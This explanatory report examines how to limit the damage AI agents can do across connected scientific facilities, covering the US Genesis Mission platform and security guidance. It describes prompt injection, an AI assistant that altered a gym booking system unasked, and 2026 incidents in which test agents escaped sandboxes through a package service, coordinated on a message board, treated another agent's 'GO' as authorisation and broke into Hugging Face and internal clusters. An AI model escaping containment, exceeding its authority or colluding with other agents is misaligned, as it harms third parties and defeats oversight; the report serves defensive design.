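# Limiting the blast radius of AI agents with access to multiple scientific facilities

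## How far one agent's failure can spread

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, with some freedom to choose its own steps. A tool is a function that another program runs for the model, such as "acquire an image" or "submit a job". Research facilities now use agents to run experiments, operate instruments and send work to supercomputers. Some programmes connect many facilities to the same agents, as the Genesis Mission in the United States does with its single platform for many laboratories.

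Engineers use "blast radius" to mean everything that someone could read, change or set in motion through a component that has failed or been taken over by an outsider. An agent working in a biology laboratory should have no way to start equipment in a chemistry laboratory or reach the systems of a nuclear site. That requires divisions in the software, the network and the login system, and they have to hold whatever goes wrong with the agent, including its own behaviour.

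### From a request to an instrument

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides an agent into a model, a set of tools and a context. The context is a running text containing the developer's instructions, the list of tools, the user's request, and each tool call so far with its result. At every step the model reads the whole context and produces either another tool call or a final answer.

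Suppose a researcher at an imaging facility asks an agent to photograph the six samples on tray 4 and report which has the most even surface. The model first outputs a short text that names a tool, "look up tray", and gives the number 4. Nothing has moved yet when this text goes to a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to agents and carries out their calls, often over a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool server queries the sample database and presents a credential, a secret or signed token that proves who is calling and what the caller may do. The query returns six positions and the notes a technician typed while loading the tray, all of which are added to the context.

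The model then requests an image at position 1. The tool server passes the request to the instrument's control software, which moves the stage and triggers the camera. If the stage is about to hit something, an interlock (a hardware or firmware control that blocks dangerous states regardless of software commands) stops it. After six images, the agent submits a job to a computing cluster, reads back the measurements and answers the researcher.

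The model produced text, and other programs acted on it with their own permissions, so the model never operated the instrument directly. The technician's notes and the cluster's output also entered the model's context, and the researcher had read neither.

### Permission and authority

A list of an agent's tools understates what the agent could do. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which also covers the effects it can cause through its permitted dealings with other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a protected file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file even though he still lacks permission.

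Blast radius is a matter of authority. Picture every agent, program and data store as a point, and draw an arrow from X to Y if X can call Y, or if Y acts on something that X writes. Let R(X) be all the points that the arrows lead to from X, including X itself, and let P(Y) be the actions that Y has permission to perform. Then the blast radius of X is

B(X) = the union of P(Y) over every Y in R(X).

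At the imaging facility, the agent's failure can spread to the tool server, the cluster and, through saved images, any program that opens them later. For example, a program in another building might adjust its settings each night based on the newest image. That program would be inside the blast radius, even though the agent has no tool for accessing it and the agent's developer may never have heard of it.

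This is a worst-case figure, since it assumes that every program along the way will pass on whatever it receives. Miller and Shapiro point out that the arrangement of permissions alone can show either that a program could never gain some access or only that it might. Knowing how the programs in between behave can rule out some of the uncertain cases. A gateway, a checkpoint that all traffic between two zones must pass and that can refuse it, rules out many of them if it forwards only three harmless requests and drops everything else.

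A language model in the same position is much harder to reason about. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a probabilistic guard might refuse unauthorised requests 99% of the time, but an attacker can still look for the 1% it allows. They think it may be impossible to build provable defences on top of such a component. When mapping how failures spread, it is therefore prudent to assume that any agent that reads a failed component's output can fail too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published jointly with government agencies in four other countries, treats structural risks as a separate class and describes cascading failures in which compromised behaviour in one component spreads to others.

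### Error, hijacking and misalignment

An agent can fail by making a mistake, such as reading "tray 4" as "tray 14" and photographing someone else's samples. It can also be hijacked, in which case it has valid credentials but follows an outsider's instructions. A misaligned agent pursues something other than what its operators want, with no outsider involved.

Hijacking usually works through prompt injection, which is text hidden in data or tool output that a model takes as an instruction. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize the news. One of the web pages it retrieves contains a hidden order to delete the user's files, and the agent, which also has a tool for running commands, deletes them. Ordinary computers can stop a document from running as a program because they keep code and data apart, but language models have no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent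 warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who explains that a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far, and that a complete fix may therefore never come. An attacker can also plant false information instead of an order, such as an installation guide from a fake source, which Kim and colleagues call data injection. The agent then does the damage while trying to be helpful.

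An everyday example of misalignment occurred in August 2026, when an AI assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had approved neither step, and the assistant could not reverse the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classified the case as goal misalignment and unintended behaviour. It is close to honest error, because the agent did achieve what the user had asked for, but the harm to the other customer is the same under either label.

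The label does matter for choosing defences, because some work against only one kind of failure. Tracking where text came from helps against hijacking. Kim and colleagues built a system that splits an agent in two: a trusted part with access to sensitive tools, and an untrusted part with restricted privileges that reads outside material. The trusted part sees a reference number in place of the outside text. In tests on two suites of agent tasks, AgentDojo and AgentBench OS, no attack succeeded. The share of tasks that agents completed securely rose from about 28% to about 56% on AgentDojo, and from below 3% to about 68% on AgentBench OS. Those are large gains, but more than four in ten AgentDojo tasks still lacked a secure result. The design is also not meant to address hallucination, the model's own false output, so it does not help when an agent misreads a trustworthy request.

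Range checks can catch accidental errors more easily than deliberate misuse. A tool server that rejects tray numbers above 12 will stop an agent that misreads a tray number as 14, but a hijacker or a misaligned agent can pick a number within the limit. Identity checks keep out unauthorized users, but they don't stop a hijacked agent because its credentials are genuine.

A missing tool, a closed network route and an interlock work the same way against all three failures. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* prioritizes deterministic safeguards like these, set outside the model, on the assumption that an attacker who controls the text may as well have direct access to the tools. If the remaining risk is still too high, the agency advises that the task may be a bad use for a language model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

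### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Most of the ideas behind these limits predate AI agents by decades. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting data on shared machines in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The most quoted is least privilege, under which every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose, they wrote, is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Two of the other principles also recur in the design of agent systems. Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until a rule grants it. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, even when the access looks just like the previous one.

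Everyday computers routinely break the rule of least privilege. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs only a window, some mouse clicks and perhaps one file for saved games. It runs with all of its user's permissions, so it could read all of that user's e-mail without breaking any rule of the system. Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Such a program always holds its permissions because of whose account it runs under, and never has to state which one it is using or why.

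*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" of what can go wrong, set at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in the system directory where it was installed, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

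Hardy finds no one clearly to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when someone else gave the compiler the extra permission. Blocking the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have prevented legitimate requests. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to declare whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The rule for when a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

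According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler drew authority from two sources and could not distinguish between them. Security engineers now call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which in computer security means an unforgeable permission for a named action on a named resource. Miller and Shapiro trace the idea to a 1966 design for shared computers, in which each computation carried a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object and specified what the computation could do with it, such as read it but not write to it. Hardy's compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would hand over another for the debugging output. A customer who had no capability for the billing file would have nothing to hand over. A capability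 combines the file's name with the right to write to it, so nobody can supply one without the other.

Capabilities can also be revoked. Miller and colleagues describe how Alice can give Bob access to Carol through a forwarding program that Alice controls. When Alice turns off the forwarder, Bob can no longer use it to reach Carol, and neither can anyone he shared it with.

An agent with a broad login is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It acts on text from several sources and uses the same permissions for all of it, which is why the NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable". Separate capabilities would solve the compiler's problem because its fixed code would always use the customer's capability for debugging output and its own for statistics. A language model, however, chooses which permission to use based on a context that may contain an attacker's text. Replacing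 one broad login with sixty separate capabilities therefore changes little if the model holds all sixty at once. Something outside the model has to decide which ones it holds for each task.

That decision is hard to automate. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box, but no one could have known this before the user typed the request, and the next request will need something different. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a method that hides each risky tool from the model until the task requires it and a trusted check has recorded approval. In tests that included seven commercially hosted models, the method eliminated unauthorised exposure of high-risk tools, but it failed when injected text could forge the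 approval. Even when it works, it does not prevent misuse of a tool after approval or bad values in an approved call. The tests used tools for office actions such as sending e-mail and transferring money, which are probably easier to sort into risky and safe than laboratory instruments are. Some newer authorisation systems go further and issue a separate token for each agent action.

### Tools, networks and credentials

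At a scientific facility, least privilege has to cover tool permissions (which functions an agent may call), network reach (which machines it can reach) and credentials (whose identity and rights it uses). If a facility restricts only one of these, an agent can get around that restriction through the other two.

An agent may be able to do more than its short, harmless-looking list of tools suggests if one of those tools runs analysis scripts. A script can open its own network connections. On a flat network, where every machine can contact every other, it can contact another laboratory's tool server. Network segmentation would block that connection by dividing the network into zones and limiting the traffic between them.

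Network segmentation alone does not contain a hijacked agent, because zones that exchange data or jobs need at least one open route. The agent can send requests along that route with a valid credential, and a gateway that checks only addresses cannot distinguish them from normal traffic. Nuclear facilities limit this risk with strict zone models, in which some links let data flow in only one direction.

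Of the ways to divide access, separate credentials are the most likely to look complete when they are not. An administrator may create a login for each laboratory but store them all in one agent's configuration, so that a single failure exposes every login. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls for strict privilege controls and strong identity management, and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks for now.

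### Sixty tools at three facilities

Dividing access between facilities limits how many tools one failure can reach. If facilities A, B and C each offer 20 tools and one agent has a shared login that works at all three, a single failure reaches 60 tools.

The number of combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Three facilities with 20 tools each have 60 tools, but 2,400 ordered pairs in which an action at one facility follows an action at another (60 choices for the first action times 40 for the second). In general, k facilities with n tools each have kn tools and k(k − 1)n² such pairs, so ten facilities of the same size would have 200 tools and 36,000 pairs. Pairs matter because, as Iyer and Babu note, a tool that is benign in isolation may be dangerous in combination, and risk labels on single tools miss this. A safety officer can review the 20 tools at their own facility, but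 it is hard to imagine anyone reviewing 2,400 pairs that each involve equipment they have never worked with.

Creating three logins, one per facility, changes nothing if the same agent holds all three. If three separate agents hold one each, and there is no network route between the facilities, each agent can reach only 20 tools and no pairs of tools that span two facilities. Each facility still has 380 ordered pairs of different tools, but the local staff are at least in a position to judge them.

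Then someone adds a data folder for the facilities' joint project. Agent A saves its results there, and all three agents read it. The logins and tool lists haven't changed, so each agent still has permission for exactly 20 tools.

Suppose agent A fails and writes a file to the folder, and the file contains a wrong number or a sentence that reads like an instruction. Agent B opens the file as part of its normal work. If B's model acts on what the file says, B calls its own tools with its own valid login, so its requests look legitimate to every check at facility B. The same file can steer agent C. In the worst case, A's blast radius returns to 60 tools, and all 2,400 crossing pairs are possible again because A can arrange for actions at different facilities to happen in any order.

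| Arrangement | Tools within reach of one failed agent | Crossing pairs within reach |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one shared login | 60 | 2,400 |
| One agent holding three logins | 60 | 2,400 |
| Three agents, one login each | 20 | 0 |
| The same, plus a folder that A writes and all read: A fails | up to 60 | up to 2,400 |
| The same folder: B or C fails | 20 | 0 |

The last two rows differ because only A can write to the folder. If all three agents could write to it, a failure in any of them could reach everything. If only an outside data supplier could write to it, no agent's failure would spread through the folder, but one bad file from the supplier could hijack all three agents at once.

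Saltzer and Schroeder also had a principle for this, least common mechanism, which is to minimize what several users share and depend on, because every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between them. Their glossary defines "complete isolation" as a system in which neither information nor control can flow between compartments. Three logins come close to that without the shared folder, but the folder allows instructions to pass between compartments as data.

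The indirect path is narrower than the shared login was, because Agent B's model may not act on the planted sentence and B's tool server still applies its own range checks. The facilities could narrow it further by allowing only tables of numbers in the folder, which would keep out sentences but not false measurements. They could also have a separate agent with no tools read the files first. Removing the folder would bring the count back to 20 and zero, but it would also end the joint project.

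## The Genesis Mission: one platform for many US laboratories

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, as Zhang reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The department's 17 national laboratories work on subjects as different as fusion, biology, materials and nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* website, one platform will connect their supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, has called his vision an "Internet of Science".

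The Genesis Mission is the clearest public example of a government connecting many research facilities for AI agents to use. Hundreds of teams are to work through the same platform, at sites with very different hazards.

### The order and its platform

The order requires the Energy Secretary to set up the American Science and Security Platform. The platform is to combine supercomputers and secure cloud computing with scientific datasets, AI models for particular sciences, and tools for automated experiments and manufacturing. It is also to include AI agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate workflows.

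According to GovWin's *Genesis Mission Launched to Address Scientific Challenges*, the order gave the department 90 days to assess what industry partners could supply and 120 days to choose a first set of data and models. It allowed 240 days for a review of robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct. The department had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific challenge.

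Robotic laboratories are central to the department's ambitions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation*, a set of training slides from July 2026, lists "AI-driven autonomous laboratories" as one of 21 research topics open for funding. One diagram puts a "self-driving lab agent" in the same workflow as agents that form hypotheses, design experiments and set up simulations. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Text from a literature search could therefore influence a robot several steps later in the workflow.

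Much of the software comes from an older project, the American Science Cloud. Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, describes it as a cloud-like layer over the department's existing computing centres and networks, with almost no connection to commercial cloud companies. Congress provided $40 million for it four months before the order, and Genesis then adopted it. The project's team says users will be able to control instruments as well as train models and move data between sites.

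### What is running in late 2026

The department showed the platform publicly on 22 July 2026 in a pre-recorded video. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that 278 teams from 342 institutions would gain access to it. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* used the same figure for the organisations that get access to the American Science Cloud through the first funding round. By November there were 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) for the mission's first anniversary.

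These figures count institutions in funded teams, and probably fewer have logged in. The American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* instructions limit access to teams that are in the first, smaller phase of the programme and have approval to use one service, the Model Access Gateway.

That gateway, which connects researchers to language models and MCP tool servers, is the part of the platform they can most clearly use today. In late October 2026, the American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* page listed a chat interface and a basic agent builder as available. It listed agentic workflows, data discovery and model evaluations as "planned but not yet active".

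Research teams can run their own agents without waiting for those features. The Department of Energy points them to several frameworks, including MADA, which divides simulation work among specialist agents, and Academy, which coordinates long-running agents across several computing sites. The department's *MADA Setup Reference Card v2* (2026) tells users to create a personal access token for the gateway, which MADA then uses to call a model. What else the agent can reach depends on the tools and logins its team supplies. An agent could therefore use a Genesis model and a laboratory's own job system at the same time, even though the platform's central agent service isn't active yet.

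| Part of the platform | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gateway to AI models, with chat and a basic agent builder | Running, for approved first-phase teams |
| Single sign-on with laboratory accounts | Running, for some laboratories directly |
| Lux supercomputer | Online |
| Agent frameworks that teams install themselves | Available |
| Agentic workflows and data discovery in the gateway | Planned |
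| Instrument control through the American Science Cloud | Stated aim; teams are trying early prototypes of the cloud's services |
| Multi-agent workflows on classified systems | Planned |

The planned platform is much larger than the present service. *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, an April 2026 fact sheet from the Department of Energy, describes a platform that keeps hundreds of agents running on long scientific tasks and gives secure access to experimental and production facilities.

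### Why connect the laboratories

Suppose a team wants a new alloy for a reactor part. It simulates candidates on a supercomputer at one laboratory, has samples made at a second and examines them with X-rays at a third. If someone has to apply for an account at each site, transfer the files and book the next machine, one round of the experiment could take weeks, mostly spent waiting. An agent that could pass results along and request the next step might complete the same round in a day or two. The Livermore slides include the question of what ten-year problem a team could solve in two years if it had 200 people, unlimited AI, the largest computers and robotic experiments.

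Some of the funded projects are too broad for one site. Idaho National Laboratory leads a 32-partner collaboration called Prometheus, which will apply AI to nuclear energy, from plant design and licensing to construction and operations. Sharing data is another reason to connect laboratories, because measurements from many instruments can train better models than one laboratory's archive. Smaller institutions also gain access to models and computers they could not buy. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, told the July audience that the platform "levels the playing field".

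Scientists outside the programme's management have argued for similar networks. A 2025 community roadmap proposed the Autonomous Interconnected Science Lab Ecosystem (AISLE), on the grounds that today's autonomous laboratories cannot collaborate across institutions. It called for shared control of equipment at different institutions and common ways for agents to communicate.

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have also designed agents that coordinate a supercomputer and a manufacturing facility. They simulated the manufacturing facility, so although the work is evidence that agents can organise such a task, it can't show whether a real factory's access rules and safety systems would hold if an agent failed.

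The benefits so far are mostly expectations, but the reasoning behind them is sound, and delays between sites are a real problem. The alloy team needs data and requests to move quickly between laboratories, but it doesn't follow that one agent should hold working credentials at all three.

### Rules for data, users and software

The order makes the Energy Secretary responsible for meeting classification, supply-chain and federal cybersecurity requirements. It also calls for strict vetting of users and requires outside collaborators to follow privacy and export-control rules. These requirements do not specify how the department should divide an agent's permissions.

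The Department of Energy's general policy on generative AI exempts most basic and applied research, but it covers research to develop particular AI applications for the department or the nation, with Genesis as the example. The policy excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, so it provides no guidance for the classified side of the platform.

The Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety* gives teams more specific advice. Teams must keep classified, export-controlled, proprietary and other restricted data out of an AI service unless the data's owner and the responsible institution have approved that exact service and workflow. Results derived from controlled data, such as summaries, may need the same protection as the data. Teams must also check whether one workflow can read private data, take in outside content and send information out. An agent with all three abilities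 could leak the data after a prompt injection, so the department tells teams to remove one of the abilities or put an enforced control or a person between them.

Users are vetted in two steps. The American Science Cloud reviews each application for an account, although its instructions don't give the criteria. The scientist in charge of a project, or a deputy, then approves each new member. Approval covers the person, and the department warns that access to a model or agent does not by itself authorise any use of data or any tool action.

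To limit supply-chain risks, the department tells teams to treat tool servers, plug-ins and downloaded models as software that runs with the user's permissions. A team should review what each one can read, change and contact, pin the version in use, and repeat the review before every update. These precautions matter more on a shared platform, where researchers can connect their own tools for others to use, because one faulty tool server could otherwise affect every team that installed it.

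### Limits on what agents may do

Many of the department's rules for agents follow the principles of Saltzer and Schroeder. Teams should start with read-only access and grant only the files, tools and network destinations that the current task needs. Authorisation must be enforced outside the model, because an instruction such as "never delete files" in a prompt "is not an access control". A scheduler, database or gateway must refuse the forbidden action.

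Some actions also need a person's approval, including large computing jobs, changes to shared data or permissions, and any control of equipment. The reviewer should see the exact action and its parameters. The department wants approval requests to be rare enough that people read them, and advises teams that get too many to tighten the agent's permissions.

Under one rule, which addresses Hardy's confused deputy, "a request from another agent does not carry that agent's authority." If an agent in a biology laboratory asks one in a chemistry laboratory to start a reaction, the chemistry agent should treat the message as untrusted data and act only within its own permissions. The chemistry agent may still be persuaded to do something that those permissions allow.

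For physical equipment, the department wants interlocks, limits and emergency stops in hardware or control logic that the AI system cannot change. Teams should try new workflows in simulation first, and an operator must be able to take manual control at any time. Teams also need a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, such as killing its process or revoking its credential.

The Livermore slides include similar recommendations from a working meeting on Genesis agents, which sorted tasks into four levels. Literature searches and coding help are at level 1 and need logs, a spending cap and a list of permitted tools. For level 4, which covers instruments, scarce resources and physical systems, the participants asked for a fixed protocol, least privilege, separate monitoring and a kill switch. They also recommended that teams use the lowest level that gives the scientific result they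 need and move up only when test results and experience justify it.

This is good advice and covers most of the failures that could spread from one tool to another, but it is only guidance for teams to apply. The department calls it a starting point that doesn't replace each institution's own rules, so an agent working at three laboratories may face three sets of requirements. One of the 21 research topics is cybersecurity for AI-driven science, including the decision chains of autonomous laboratories, which suggests the department does not consider the problem solved.

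### Where one laboratory's permissions end

Users of the American Science Cloud prove who they are through single sign-on, and then need permission to use its resources. Researchers at Argonne, Berkeley, Oak Ridge and SLAC can sign in with their existing accounts, and staff at several other laboratories use a department-wide login. Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge told FedScoop that this had been both a technical and an administrative challenge.

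The American Science Cloud awards computing time, model use and other resources to projects, and people gain access by joining a project. The exposure is fairly small for now because first-phase projects receive access to the model gateway and its tools. If later projects also receive instruments at several laboratories, a credential that covers a whole project would, by design, work across those laboratories, like the shared login in the earlier three-facility example.

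The department's security guidance and infrastructure fact sheet do not explain how the platform stops an agent's permissions at one laboratory from applying at another. Neither do the American Science Cloud's account and gateway instructions, which describe three project roles (principal investigator, co-investigator and member), all for people, and no separate kind of account for an agent. The department's minimum tests include blocking access to another project's data and refusing unauthorised tools, but these tests would protect a second laboratory's equipment only if someone had already marked its tools as off limits.

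A design for federated access may well exist. The Department of Energy's *Getting Started for Genesis Mission Performers* advertises a guide to the subject, with an illustration of a layer between users' agents and the laboratories' resources. Some evidence also suggests that each site will keep control of what it owns. In slides from May 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes data collections that join the platform through a common gateway while their owners remain responsible for access. NERSC, one of the department's computing centres, already works this way for people. Its *Federated Identity* explains that when someone logs in with an outside account, the centre matches it to a local identity that determines what they can use.

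If the whole platform follows that pattern, permission to run a microscope at one laboratory will not be valid at another. The remaining danger is that an agent could act at both by running under the account of a researcher who has valid permissions at each. To avoid this, the department recommends giving agents their own limited identities "where possible", and short-lived credentials where systems support them.

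Washington Technology's *The Genesis Mission has a security problem* (2026), a commentary published a month before the demonstration, calls access across separately run systems "an almost entirely unsolved problem" in federal supercomputing. Its example is a job that runs on a laboratory computer, a commercial cloud and a data store shared with outside partners, each with its own rules. The sign-on service has since addressed part of this criticism by establishing who the user is, but it doesn't determine what an agent may do on each system.

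### What six cyber agencies recommend

In May 2026, between the launch of Genesis and the demonstration of its platform, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The other five were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

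The agencies' recommendations on privilege address the problem that permissions tend to outlast the reason for granting them. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that decision, so an attacker who takes over a scheduling component can use account functions that should have required a new check each time. The agencies want systems to check permission at every request, issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and withdraw extra rights as soon as a subtask ends. An agent should never be able to change its own privileges. Any permission it passes to another agent should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

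Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys, so that a service can tell it apart from its user and from other agents. Operators should keep a registry of approved agents and refuse any agent or key that is not in it. Genesis has the beginnings of such a registry. Livermore plans a descriptive card for every agent, model and computing resource on the platform, and the department offers teams a template that covers an agent's tools, authentication and side effects. Because a card only describes an agent, the catalogue of cards would have to be connected to the systems that accept or refuse requests before it could serve as the registry the agencies have in mind.

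The isolation advice is the most relevant to a platform with many laboratories. The agencies recommend dividing agents into separate zones, isolating high-risk agents in their own zones, and preventing all agents from altering the logs. They also suggest separate roles, such as an orchestrator that plans, a reader that gathers information and an actuator that carries out actions, with strict controls on handoffs between them. In the alloy project, an agent that reads X-ray results would be unable to start the furnace, and the agent that runs the furnace would never open a web page.

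Shared memory could weaken those divisions. Participants in the Genesis working meeting called memory the platform's most urgent need and included "group memory" for knowledge shared within a project or facility. It would work much like the shared folder that reconnected three separate agents in the earlier example. But the participants specified that memory should have a limited scope, follow access policies and record where its contents came from. The department also advises teams to limit who can write to an agent's memory and to remove old entries, so that one session can't influence the next unnoticed.

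The agencies recommend a central policy service that decides on every request, which is in some tension with their other advice. One service for all 17 laboratories would apply rules consistently and could cut off a failed agent everywhere at once, but if the service failed, it could open or close access to every site. It would be safer for each laboratory to run its own service and refuse requests when it can't complete a check. That would also fit Livermore's plan to leave access decisions with the owners of the data. However, the laboratories would have to maintain 17 sets of rules and would be slower to act against an agent active at several sites.

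The sharpest disagreement is over which tasks agents should do at all. The Genesis working meeting allows for agents at instruments and safety-relevant facilities if the level 4 controls are in place. The six agencies would keep agents out of high-risk work until security practices and standards mature. Both positions would let an agent take another image of a harmless sample, which is a low-risk task even though it moves a physical machine. They conflict over higher-risk tasks such as changing the operating conditions of a reactor experiment, where the agencies' advice on AI in industrial control systems also applies.

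The department could follow most of the May guidance without giving up the platform. The alloy team's results could move between laboratories automatically as tables of measurements, and an agent at each laboratory could propose the next step using only local tools and a local credential. A gateway would check each request as it arrived. Argonne has a design for dividing permissions this way within a single facility, its Advanced Photon Source. Each handoff would slow the team somewhat, and no agent could both replan the whole experiment and carry out the new plan by itself. For metal samples the delay may be annoying, and laboratories will be tempted to remove the checks after a few months without trouble.

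## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

Much of the advice to Genesis teams relies on boundaries outside the model, such as a gateway that refuses a request whatever the agent does. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' computers after getting past such boundaries or finding them missing. No outsider had hijacked the agents. They were taking tests of hacking skill and broke into real systems to complete the tests.

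The incidents involved no laboratory equipment, but they provide some of the most detailed public evidence on containment because both companies published what they had meant to block, what failed and when they noticed.

### The zones OpenAI intended

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It switched off some of the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full ability. Most of the later activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

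OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the intended layout. Each run had its own sandbox, a confined environment where a program can reach only what its operators provide. The sandboxes were separate from OpenAI's internal systems and the public internet, and agents in different runs were not supposed to have contact with each other.

The agents needed to install ordinary software packages but had no internet connection, so OpenAI ran an internal service that fetched packages from outside and passed them on. Many sandboxes used this one service, with the same credential. The service was connected both to all of those sandboxes and to the internet.

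The agents got out of their test environments by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. When an agent tried to connect directly, OpenAI's block stopped it.

### What the agents reached

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the most affected. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of its production workers, which process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several computer clusters. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first disclosure that the models had also entered four accounts at four other services, using credentials already exposed on the internet.

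Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster that supported the sandboxes. They read 956 entries in a store of secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or products.

Some security boundaries limited what the agents could reach. One agent took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, but could not get from there into Modal's platform. At Hugging Face, an agent obtained a worker's temporary credential but could read only that worker's machine, because the system refused its requests for wider access. Other agents got further by other routes.

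### A shared service becomes a meeting place

The package service also connected agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. In May, agents began leaving notes on it for one another. The shared credential already let them write files, so they didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

By July the notes had grown into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The package service had the same effect as the shared folder in the three-facility example.

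OpenAI had tried to close this channel in early July by removing the shared credential from new workloads and rebuilding the service, which also wiped the notes. Two days later the agents had a new board. According to Wijk and colleagues, the minimal permissions needed to install packages were enough to create it. Least privilege can't close a channel when the permission a task needs also lets an agent leave a message. The service would have had to hide each user's activity from the others.

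The messages changed what some agents did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the written reasoning of an agent that paused because its task did not cover real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The Department of Energy's rule that such requests carry no authority would have helped only if a system outside the agent had enforced it.

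### Almost eight weeks of warnings

Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access. On 20 July, OpenAI learned that its agents were probably the intruders.

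The agents had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, almost eight weeks before that alert.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note for other agents | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team saw some of the activity at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the package service | Responders traced an alert to the test and let it continue |
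| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it stopped | Took it offline, revoked credentials and began a rebuild |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Had restarted the tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of a research cluster | Investigated an alert and stopped the tests |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. The people who led the response in July had not learned from the internal team's observations in May how significant the message board was.

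Laboratories can learn most from the decision of 27 June. Responders knew by then that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network, yet the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Odd behaviour may have seemed normal in a hacking test. It may also seem normal in a self-driving laboratory, where some experiments will be ones no person would have thought of. Staff therefore need a written list of events that stop a run even if there is an innocent explanation.

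### The connection Anthropic did not know about

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude attacked the same organisation in four of the six runs, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

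Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine on a made-up network and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the environments. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet, so Claude could get online without breaking out. Both companies believed that Claude had no internet access, and Anthropic told it so in the prompt.

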